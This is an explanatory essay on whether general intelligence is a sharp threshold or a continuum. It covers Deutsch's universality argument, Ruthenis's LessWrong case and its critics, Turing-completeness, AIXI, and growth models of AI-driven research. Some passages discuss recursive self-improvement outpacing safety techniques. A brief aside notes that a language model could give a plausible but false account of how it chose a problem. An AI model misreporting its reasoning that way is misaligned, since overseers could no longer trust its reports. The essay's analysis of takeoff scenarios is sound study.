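# Is General Intelligence a Sharp Threshold or a Continuum of Capabilities?

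## What do "threshold" and "continuum" mean for general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including new kinds. A chess program lacks it because it can only play chess, while humans are the usual example of having it. Researchers disagree about what lies between the two. Some think a system is narrow until it crosses a line, after which it can in principle come to understand anything. Others think there is no such line and that systems differ only in how much they can do.

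The disagreement affects how people should prepare for more capable artificial intelligence (AI). If generality comes in degrees, engineers can study how today's systems fail and apply most of what they learn to slightly stronger ones. If it arrives all at once, experience with systems below the threshold may be a poor guide to the first system above it.

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that it does not and that human generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. As evidence, he said that people play chess badly because they cannot hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal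 intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that a general system with enough time, memory and data could learn anything that can be computed, and that both brains and AI models are roughly such systems. Both may be right, because LeCun was talking about how well people do with the memory they have, and Hassabis about what they could do without that limit.

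### Two views and an intermediate one

The threshold view holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that having it makes a large difference in ability. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt that acquiring general intelligence makes much difference right away. The physicist David Deutsch argues that minds become universal in a single jump. Others look for a missing component, such as the ability to form new concepts and build further concepts from them without end. General minds can still differ in speed, memory and knowledge, and a newly general system need not be impressive at once.

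On the continuum view, generality comes in degrees and grows as a system gains abilities. A system that translates, writes code and plans a journey is more general than one that only translates, but no point marks where a system becomes general outright. Supporters can point to many skills, such as chess and translation, that people once expected to require a general mind and that engineers achieved without one. Some also reject the idea that a general intelligence must be able to do everything. Researchers at UC San Diego, whose argument Erika Johnson reports for the University of California, note that people count as generally intelligent even though they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

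Helen Toner points out in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has many definitions, and that AI abilities are so uneven that a system can meet some of them while falling far short of others. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" and places today's best systems inside it. This is roughly what one would expect if the continuum view were true, but it is weak evidence, because people can use a term loosely even when a sharp threshold exists.

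Another long-running dispute, over whether intelligence is one thing or many, is easy to confuse with this one. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who believe in a single universal capacity, from pluralists, who see a variety of capacities tied to particular settings. They argue that the two camps read the same evidence in opposite ways: steady gains from larger models look to realists like an approach to universal intelligence, and to pluralists like separate gains on separate tests. A realist need not believe in a threshold, however. One of their examples of realism is a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

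Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment in which it might have to act, V is the agent's expected reward there, and w is that environment's weight. The sum runs over a very large class of environments. The formula measures intelligence as a single quantity but sets no threshold for generality. An agent that does slightly better in one environment gets a slightly higher total.

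The intermediate view is that a smoothly changing quantity can carry a system across a real threshold. The standard illustration is nuclear fission, which *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to AI. In a lump of uranium, each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, and the physics of each collision stays the same. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.99, there are about 904 after ten generations and practically none after a thousand. If k is 1.01, there are about 1,105 after ten generations and about 21 million after a thousand.

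So the line at k = 1 is real, although nothing jumps as k passes it, and the two reactions look much alike for the first few generations. The analogy works only if intelligence has a counterpart to k, some process whose output feeds back into itself. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest AI systems that build better AI systems, and also consider a mixture of abilities that must all be good enough before any of them is useful. They admit that nobody knows where such a line would be. If they are right that there may be one, smooth progress so far does not by itself show that the continuum view is correct.

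### Three senses of "jump"

People who ask whether AI will "jump" may mean any of three things. A jump in mechanism means that training assembles a new component or procedure inside the system. A jump relative to inputs is a large gain in ability from a small addition of computing power, data or research effort. A jump over calendar time is a large gain in ability within a few weeks or months.

These can occur separately. A new mechanism might at first control so little of a system's behavior that tests barely detect it. Ability can also rise steadily with inputs but jump over time, if the inputs start to increase faster. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on this distinction. It assumes that general abilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but explicitly does not assume the same for calendar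 time.

For example, suppose that each fixed batch of research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software and adds 10 points to a score of overall ability. Suppose also that AI systems do the research, so each doubling lets them finish the next batch twice as fast. The first batch takes a year.

| Batches of research completed | Ability score | Months the last batch took | Months since the start |
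|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 120 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 130 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 140 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.75 | 23.25 |
| 6 | 160 | 0.375 | about 23.6 |

The score rises linearly with research effort, but in calendar time it rises 10 points in the first year and 50 in the second, with 30 of those 50 coming in the last three months. If people had done all the research at the original pace, the six batches would have taken six years.

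The example is a special case of a growth model that the DeepMind paper takes from economics. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, the efficiency A of its software grows as

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much is gained by putting more effort in at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When γ is above 1, which is the same as λ/β being above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table has γ = 2, a very favorable value. With γ at 1.2 and the same first year, six doublings would take about 52 months. Below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last.

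It is unclear which case is realistic. The paper cites estimates of λ/β from other kinds of software: 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and a median above 1 in several other fields, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The model leaves out the experiments AI research needs, which biases its estimates of speed upward, and holds computing power fixed, which biases them downward.

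Some of this feedback already exists. The evaluation group METR studied it at the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) interprets the findings to mean that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback loop later.

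A leap between two successive models can also be misleading. If a developer trains the new model with ten times the computing power of the old one, the public sees only two distant points on a curve and may mistake the gap between them for a break in the curve.

Whether AI's effects on society would be sudden is a separate question. In Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts, because businesses and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks, from power, the capacity to change the world, which depends on what people allow a system to do. Their argument is mostly about power, so it could hold even if a system crossed a threshold in capability. They make a partial exception for AI that improves itself. They doubt this will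 lead to runaway improvement, but want early warning in case it does.

### Natural thresholds and policy thresholds

A threshold can mark a change in the thing being measured, as when water freezes at 0°C, or it can be a line that people had to draw somewhere, such as a speed limit, even though nothing changes in the car at that speed. AI developers and lawmakers mostly use the second kind. A policy threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such levels "tripwire capabilities" and defines them as thresholds that people set in advance and tie to commitments to act. Its examples include AI that could dramatically strengthen a moderately resourced state's cyber operations and AI that could automate AI research.

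A policy threshold is useful even if ability is perfectly continuous, just as a speed limit is useful even though speed is continuous. The existence of policy thresholds is therefore not evidence that general intelligence has a sharp threshold. Policy thresholds and real thresholds in ability may coincide in places, most likely at automated AI research, which Toner also lists among the milestones that could set off a real phase change.

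### Universal machines

The clearest model for the threshold view comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that consists of an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With the right rules, this simple device can run every known method of calculation that a person or computer can carry out step by step.

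Turing then showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and it works through the description rule by rule. This is why one laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program without being rewired. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

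Turing-completeness is a sharp threshold. A device with a fixed number of internal states and no tape cannot check whether brackets match in strings of arbitrary length, however fast it runs, because deep enough nesting requires more states than it has. The threshold is also low, since some systems with only a handful of rules are Turing-complete. It concerns only what a machine can eventually compute, so a universal machine may need longer than the age of the universe for a task that a specialized device finishes in a second. Turing's result does not establish whether minds have a comparable threshold, or whether crossing it would bring much practical ability.

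### Language models

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer recalculates a list of numbers for every token using the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

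What the layers compute depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and nudges the weights to make the errors smaller. In later stages, developers also reward the model for correct answers or completed tasks.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in sequence before it must produce a token. A chain of thought eases this limit. The model writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering, so a longer text gives it more steps. An agent goes further by running the model in a loop with external memory and tools such as a web browser. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an agent asked to play chess could download a chess engine. Whether the model is general is therefore a different question from whether the whole agent is general.

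The strongest of these systems can now do some work at the limit of human ability. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Kai Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line computer-checked proof. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding, and that METR's staff found none of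 the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful.

Theorems about transformers concern expressivity, which is what a network design could compute under some setting of its weights, while experiments measure learnability, which is what training on data leads it to compute. For instance, some setting of the weights may add numbers of any length, while training on sums of up to 20 digits produces a different setting that fails at 30 digits. A proof about expressivity can rule out an ability for a given design, but it cannot show that any trained model has that ability.

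## Why does David Deutsch hold that minds become universal in one jump?

Turing's universal machine follows whatever instructions people put on its tape. David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks minds have a comparable threshold for creating explanations. *The Beginning of Infinity* (Deutsch, 2011) describes explanations as claims about what exists and how it behaves. The claim that stars are hot spheres in which nuclear reactions release energy is an explanation, but a table of where they will appear tomorrow night is not. A mind above the threshold is a universal explainer, meaning that it can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

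The argument runs mainly through chapters 3, 6 and 7 of the book. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A small change to the rules of a limited system can make it universal, so that it covers everything in its domain.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so with the right program a computer could think.
3. Brains are themselves universal computers, apart from limits on speed and memory, and tools can extend both.
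4. Everything in nature has an explanation. To suppose that some explanations are closed to people, for reasons other than speed and memory, is in effect to believe in the supernatural.
5. People can therefore explain anything that has an explanation.
6. The abilities that make up a mind, such as creativity and consciousness, seem to have arrived together in humans, and nobody has given a good reason to think that they can come separately.
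7. Artificial general intelligence will therefore also arrive in one jump, from something much less powerful.

Deutsch says he is guessing that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he finds lower levels of universality conceivable. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he also said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is.

### Numerals, alphabets and computers

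Number systems show what Deutsch means by a jump. Tally marks can already represent every whole number. A goatherd makes one mark for each goat that leaves the pen and crosses one out for each that returns. But arithmetic with tallies is hardly better than counting the goats again, since taking twenty from forty means crossing out twenty marks one at a time.

Roman numerals let people add without counting. To add two numbers in the early system, which had no subtractive forms such as IV, people wrote them side by side, sorted the symbols by value and replaced groups with larger symbols. Seven plus eight became VIIVIII, then VVIIIII, then XV. The method worked less well as numbers grew, because the largest symbol stood for 1,000. Numerals from 2,000 on began with a row of identical symbols, which people had to count. Adding a symbol for a larger number would only make the same problem start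 at a higher number.

Place-value notation removes it with ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its position. In 204, the 2 means two hundred, and the 0 keeps it in the hundreds place. The table gives the number of symbols each system needs.

| Number | Tally marks | Early Roman numerals | Place value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
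| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

The Roman numeral for 2,000 is shorter than the place-value one. Place value's advantage appears only with larger numbers, but then grows without limit.

Some notations could not express certain numbers. The largest Greek symbol, M, stood for 10,000, and a numeral written above it multiplied it, so 24 above M meant 240,000. If the Greeks had allowed another M beneath the result, and let this step be repeated, they could have written any number. Archimedes, who wanted to calculate how many grains of sand would fill the heavens, devised a system of powers instead. As Deutsch tells it, he capped the exponents, so the system stopped at about 1 followed by 800 million zeros. He then extended it and capped the extension too. Dropping the cap would have been enough to make the system universal, because its rule could then have been applied to its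 own results without limit.

Writing systems made a similar jump. Suppose English used pictures for words. A scribe could write "treason" with the pictures for "tree" and "sun", which together sound roughly like it. That rule covers some words that have no picture of their own, but not new words of one syllable. If each picture instead stands for the first sound of its word, the scribe can spell "treason" with a tent, a rock, an eagle, a zebra and a nose. The same rule covers every other English word, including words nobody has coined yet.

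With computers, the change was to let a machine control its own instructions. In the 1820s Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine to calculate mathematical tables. He later realized that a machine could do any calculation a human clerk could if it could punch new instruction cards for itself and choose which to read next. He never managed to build one. More than a century later, American engineers designed ENIAC to solve the equations for aiming large guns, and after World War II people used it for weather forecasting and work on the hydrogen bomb.

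The logician Barry Cooper objects to the ENIAC example. In *The Machine as Data*, Cooper (2015) grants that such machines may have been Turing-complete, but argues that universality "needs to be built in" and does not happen by accident. Turing's universal machine handles programs as data, and Cooper thinks this took deliberate design. If he is right, Deutsch is wrong that people often stumble on universality while solving a narrower problem, though universality could still be all or nothing.

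These jumps also had little effect at first. The Babylonians had a place-value system by about 1900 BCE, but it used 59 digits and had no zero, and everyday sums were harder in it than in Roman numerals. A few European scholars adopted Indian numerals in the tenth century, but everyday use came centuries later. Deutsch blames such delays on a lack of interest in universality for its own sake. The history supports a sharp line in what a system could do, but not the idea that crossing it brings large practical gains right away.

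Deutsch adds that every jump to universality happens in a digital system, because only digital systems can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose goatherds record the total length of their flock by letting out string to match each goat. Each measurement is slightly off, and the errors add up until the record is useless. If they instead represent whole numbers by whole inches and trim the string to the nearest inch after each step, they remove an error of a tenth of an inch every time and can go on indefinitely. This example also fits the intermediate view from the previous section, because measurement can improve smoothly, but trimming reliably restores the right value only once the error is below half an inch.

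### From computing to explaining

Whole numbers and computable functions have exact definitions, so a mathematician can check that a system covers all of them. Nobody has defined the set of all explanations that exactly, so Deutsch needs further reasons to think that the ability to explain is all or nothing.

Deutsch gave some of his reasons to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. He said that brains are Turing-complete, so their hardware differs from that of any other thinking machine only in speed and memory, and all other differences are in software. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make intricate enough changes to its neurons. Patel brought up a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like a small act of guessing and testing. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program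 for coping with new surroundings, and that running it involves no creativity.

Deutsch argues that the human program has no limit because thinking can skip steps. Evolution changes organisms a little at a time, and each version has to survive, but an aircraft engineer can imagine paper wings, see what is wrong with them and move on without building anything. Deutsch told Naval that being universal means people "can get to any idea" and then criticize it.

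In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), Deutsch also argued that a limited explainer would be of little use. Nobody in 1900 would have named the properties of the uranium atom as the knowledge that would supply plentiful electricity in 2000, yet a machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. He concluded that any system with a fixed range of ideas eventually reaches a dead end.

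That is a good reason to expect a limited explainer to get stuck, but it may explain a great deal first. Roman numerals were good enough for calculating wages and taxes, although they were not universal. Minds below Deutsch's threshold could likewise differ widely in how much they explain, and some could be very capable. So even if his threshold exists, there could be a long and useful continuum below it.

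### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch wrote in 2011 that chatbots could become much better at imitating people without coming any closer to thinking, because a system can improve at imitation gradually but becomes universal all at once. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's theory that people guess at explanations and then criticize and test the guesses, and never derive explanations from data. If that is right, a system that only extracts patterns from text is doing something different from what people do, not a weaker version of it.

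In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) found many of the book's arguments persuasive but called its rejection of induction "deeply problematic" if it means that evidence cannot make a general law more probable. If Barnum is right, a system can gain some knowledge of general laws from data, which weakens the case against language models.

Deutsch kept this view after language models became useful. He told Pinker that he would not want to lose ChatGPT but saw no sign of AGI. An earlier episode of Naval's series has chapters titled "ChatGPT is Not a Step Towards AGI" and "The Binary of Personhood and Non-Personhood". Deutsch also thinks that a creative system cannot be obedient, since it must be able to revise its own goals. If so, an assistant's reliably doing what its users ask would be evidence that it is not creative.

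OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test to Deutsch on September 24, 2025, at an event covered in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. In the test, a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and can tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

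By this standard, solving a hard problem is not enough. If people pick a famous problem and give it to a model, the model's success is no evidence that it chose what to work on. The standard is also hard to apply, because a language model can write a plausible story about choosing its problem even if the story is false.

Windows Central's report on Altman's proposal includes a further objection, that a model could pass the test and still do badly in many other subjects. Deutsch can answer that such a model would merely lack knowledge, and that whatever can create one deep explanation can in principle create the others. Someone who holds the continuum view would see a brilliant system with real gaps. The test cannot settle which view is right, because it covers only one explanation.

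### Can a finite mind be universal?

Every real brain and computer has finite memory, so none is strictly a universal machine. A limit on how much a mind can hold might also limit which ideas it can understand. If an idea made sense only to someone who held a thousand parts of it in mind at once, a person who can hold only a few might never understand it, however long they tried.

Deutsch told Pinker that his own computer has finite memory and will eventually break down, but behaves exactly like a universal machine until it reaches those limits. People can add memory with paper or computers. Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy. Even without that technology, though, a person with enough paper and time can follow any program, because the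 head of a Turing machine has only a finite number of internal states and keeps everything else on the tape.

A person can follow a program without understanding it. In Babbage's day, clerks known as "computers" compiled tables of logarithms and cosines for navigators. A clerk could get every figure right without knowing anything about navigation. In the same way, someone could work line by line through a program that understands an alien science and learn none of the science.

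Deutsch accepts the distinction. He told Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to program it. So the fact that brains are universal computers does not show that people can understand everything. That conclusion depends on the claim that an explanation people could never grasp would be supernatural, which is the weakest step in the argument. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural. Nature could be lawful and still contain things that human minds could never learn to understand.

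Deutsch answers that any ability people lack must come from either more hardware or a different program, and that people could add both to themselves. This standard for universality is too weak if it counts changes made from outside, because apes would then be universal too, since Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind. Otherwise, he needs to show that people can reach every possible way of thinking through their own learning, and the comparison with computers does not show that.

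Another objection is that a person with a pencil is a different system from a person alone. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. We should treat machines the same way, so if people may use paper, a language model may use files and tools, and we are comparing a person with an agent. It also matters what a mind can do with its notes. A mathematician who cannot hold a long proof in mind can still understand it by dividing it into lemmas and remembering what each one establishes, whereas a clerk who copies the symbols does not understand it. Some writers think this ability to compress many parts into one new concept is the real threshold.

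Differences between people are another difficulty for Deutsch, who holds that everyone without serious brain damage has the same range. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driver's license. He also cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families. Deutsch replied that people with low literacy lack knowledge or the wish to acquire it, and suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that affects how adults treat them. The threshold view does not depend on this last explanation, since people could differ from birth in speed and memory and still all be above the threshold.

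### Specialized brains and the no-free-lunch theorem

Pinker doubts that general intelligence is a useful idea. He thinks of intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each good at certain problems in certain environments. He asked why anyone would want one machine that could both fly across the Atlantic and do brain surgery. Deutsch replied that washing machines once needed custom electronics but now contain a general-purpose chip, because programming one is cheaper. Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Deutsch agreed that input and output devices will stay specialized, but thought it might still be convenient to make the underlying computation general.

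LeCun and Hassabis discussed a similar question in December 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun argued that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialized. He cited how poorly people play chess, and also the Moravec paradox: computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. Which tasks seem to require intelligence therefore depends a good deal on what human brains find hard.

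Hassabis, who distinguishes general from universal intelligence, thought that the invention of chess was better evidence of human intelligence than how well people play it. Even Magnus Carlsen has limited memory and time, he said, but people came up with chess, science and the 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are strong evidence that human intelligence has a very wide range, but they cannot show that the range is unlimited, since people would not know about inventions that were beyond them.

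Hassabis's more theoretical point, that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines, doesn't show that they are generally intelligent, because the chip in a washing machine is an approximate Turing machine too. Turing's result is only about running programs, and a general intelligence must also be able to find the right ones. Hassabis does speak of learning, but whether a particular brain or model could learn anything computable depends on how it learns, which we can't infer from its being an approximate Turing machine. Theorems discussed later show that whether a transformer is even an approximate Turing machine depends on how people run it.

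Behind Hassabis's concession that finite systems must specialize is the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in the 1990s, and he and William Macready proved another for search. Let f be a rule that might be the true one, and let E(f, A) be the average error that a learning method A makes on cases outside its training data when f is true. Then for any two methods A and B,

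Σ E(f, A) = Σ E(f, B)

where each sum runs over every possible rule f, with equal weight. Averaged over all the ways the world could be, no method beats any other on cases it has not seen.

For example, suppose four switches are each either on or off. A learner has seen two of them and must guess the other two, which could be on-on, on-off, off-on or off-off. If it guesses on-on, it gets two, one, one and none right in the four cases, for an average of one. Every other guess also averages one, and so does tossing a coin.

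This rules out a learner that does better than the rest in every imaginable world, but Hassabis was not claiming that one exists. The result depends heavily on the equal weights, because most of the rules in the sum have no pattern that anyone could learn. The actual world is very regular, and the same laws of physics apply to stars, chess players and washing machines. A learner that expects such regularities can do well in many real subjects, while the failures that offset this in the sum occur in worlds that do not exist. The theorem also does not favor either the threshold view or the continuum view. A learner might come to fit more of the actual world gradually, or all at once through some new mechanism, and the two sums would be equal either way.

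## Is there a single mechanism that makes a system generally intelligent?

A jump to general intelligence would be easier to believe in if someone could identify the new mechanism behind it. Thane Ruthenis tries to do this in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and that systems with it are far more capable and think differently. Readers argued with him at length in the comments, which contain both the clearest statement of his view and the best objections to it.

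### A way to build concepts and a planner to use them

Ruthenis begins with two precedents. Turing-completeness shows that an important ability can be all or nothing. Probability theory shows that some kinds of thinking may have only one right method, because a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules for handling uncertainty. If general intelligence is like both, there is only one way to have it, and people have it.

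Ruthenis argues that people can model any mathematical object. They can also combine many objects into a single new one that is easier to think about, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles. Ruthenis concludes that limited working memory restricts how fast people understand things but not what they can understand.

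He also argues that any agent needs this ability, because the world is too big to fit in an agent's mind and the agent has to work with summaries of it. Cells, molecules and governments all behave differently, so the agent cannot know in advance what kind of summary the next problem will require, and must be able to model anything. That conclusion is too strong, because the world is also too big for a crow's mind, and crows get by with models of the few kinds of thing that matter to them.

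In the comments, Ruthenis divides the mechanism into two parts:

1. a way to build new abstractions, flexible enough to describe any environment
2. a planner that can use any abstraction so built, without first having to practice

Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has lost all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules and gives the person an hour to prepare for a game against a machine that moves at random. The person would probably win easily. Imagining some games would help, but Ruthenis thinks the person makes most of the progress before that, by studying the rules and seeing that the center is a good square. Anyone can work this out from the structure of the game without having played it, because the center lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two.

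He thinks animals learn differently. An animal that finds a new fruit tastes it and learns at the same moment what the fruit is and whether it is good. If the animal could invent a concept just by thinking, its planning machinery would have no way to use it. So new abstractions are no use to a mind without the planner, which itself does no better than trial and error without them.

Ruthenis says that the planner is what makes a system generally intelligent, and that the planner is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness. This doesn't follow, because planners that meet the requirement could still vary widely in how many abstractions they can use and how well, just as licensed drivers range from terrible to excellent.

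### Why the mechanism might not show at first

Ruthenis expects the jump in mechanism to come somewhat before the jump in ability. When the mechanism first forms, it might get little of the system's computing power, run only occasionally or be overridden by older habits, and the system might not yet be able to direct it. Similarly, people had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilizations.

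But Ruthenis thinks the delay could be very short. If today's language models are not general, they still have fixed skills far more advanced than any animal's instincts, and they run on far more computing power than a minimal general mind would need. A general mechanism that formed inside one could use those skills and that computing power, and the model's ability might then rise sharply within a few steps of a single training run. Ruthenis compares this to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples later learns the underlying rule. He concludes that developers would get little warning and that safety techniques tested on earlier systems would fail.

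Ruthenis's account of language models explains how they could seem general without being so. If a user tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the model answers 2, although it has probably never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that training has built an arithmetic module with an empty slot for the variable's name, and that the model merely fills the slot. In his account, this module sits below one for solving equations in general, which sits below one for mathematical reasoning, and each has slots of its own. Other trees of modules handle philosophy or physics. A model could combine these modules in an enormous number of ways and still be unable to make a new one, because only training does that.

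Ruthenis admits that enough modules might amount to full general intelligence, since there may be only a limited number of truly different kinds of problem. But he objects that this could be a hopelessly inefficient way to get there. This objection is weaker than the claim that such a system could never be general, and it depends on how much computing power people have.

### Architecture, algorithm or content

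Ruthenis's most persistent critic in the comments, who posts as cfoster0, thinks there is "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock". Part of the argument is that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. A famous example is Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells step by step. A cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbor is black now, unless it and both its neighbors are all black. With a suitable starting pattern, this rule can carry out any computation, so no ordinary computer can compute anything that Rule 110 can't. If minds are similar, quite simple systems may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps even the neural networks of 1995.

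Ruthenis answers that if a simple, widely useful problem-solving algorithm existed, people would have found it last century and would now be using it in everything from calculators to image recognition. He thinks general intelligence is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb, which the networks of 1995 did not have. cfoster0 replies that a low threshold need not make anything easy, because a universal computer still needs programs, and good ones can take a lot of work to find.

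cfoster0 then asks where exactly the threshold is supposed to be, and considers three places.

The mechanism could be in the architecture, meaning the basic machinery of memory and control. Turing-completeness is a real threshold for architectures, but cfoster0 points out that computers crossed it decades ago, and thinks that people and many other animals have similarly general architectures. The remaining steps are to add memory and find better programs, and neither has a single dividing line.

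The mechanism could be in the algorithm for learning and planning. Researchers already have several algorithms that are general in principle, including gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and planning with a learned model of the world. None is efficient at everything. cfoster0 sees no reason to think that humans have a secret one, since other animals also remember their experiences, pursue goals and try new strategies.

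The last possibility is learned content, meaning a system's concepts, facts and methods. cfoster0 agrees that humans differ enormously from other animals here, but attributes the difference to language and culture, which let people pass on what they learn. This content accumulated over many generations, and people never acquired a new all-or-nothing property.

Ruthenis places the threshold at the combination of the first two, a universal architecture with a planner that can exploit it. cfoster0 replies that engineers have combined computers with planning algorithms in many ways without causing a great leap. Since 2005, for example, general game-playing programs have competed at board games whose rules they receive only shortly before play. They too start from rules and not from experience, but they are nowhere near generally intelligent. Ruthenis could reply that these programs receive the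 rules in a fixed formal language, so they never have to build a new kind of abstraction.

The tic-tac-toe example has another weakness. cfoster0 points out that even an animal with the same planner would fail the test, because nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal without language. Ruthenis replies that language itself depends on general intelligence, so an animal without language lacks it because it lacks the mechanism. cfoster0 thinks it simpler to explain the difference by language and culture alone. The person in the example also has relevant knowledge, since anyone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe still knows about lines, turns and opponents, and has probably played Connect Four. Ruthenis dismisses a language model's success at a new game because the game may resemble ones it has seen, and by that standard the person's success also proves little.

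One commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argued that the definition covers gradient descent, which can train networks for a wide variety of problems and learn unfamiliar mathematical objects. Another doubted that human thought is universal in any useful sense, because people can reliably follow only some tens of steps of a program in their heads. A third, who accepted the threshold, compared humans to programming languages that can express any program but are miserable to use, because a person needs years of education to become an aeronautical engineer. If that is right, most of the practical differences between minds arise among those that have already passed the threshold.

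### AIXI, a general planner that nobody can run

One of cfoster0's examples, AIXI, deserves a closer look because it has both parts of Ruthenis's mechanism. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it around 2000 as a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that would have produced everything it has observed so far, and treats each as a possible model of the world. It values a plan at

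Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, plan)

where the sum runs over all those programs, ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and R is the total reward that q predicts if the agent follows the plan. A plan can specify different actions for different future observations. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, discards the programs that predicted something else and starts again.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favors simple explanations. If only three programs fit the evidence, with lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits, they get about 80 percent, 20 percent and less than 0.1 percent of the total weight. The programs cover every computable way the world could be, so AIXI never lacks a concept it needs, and its planner uses all the programs.

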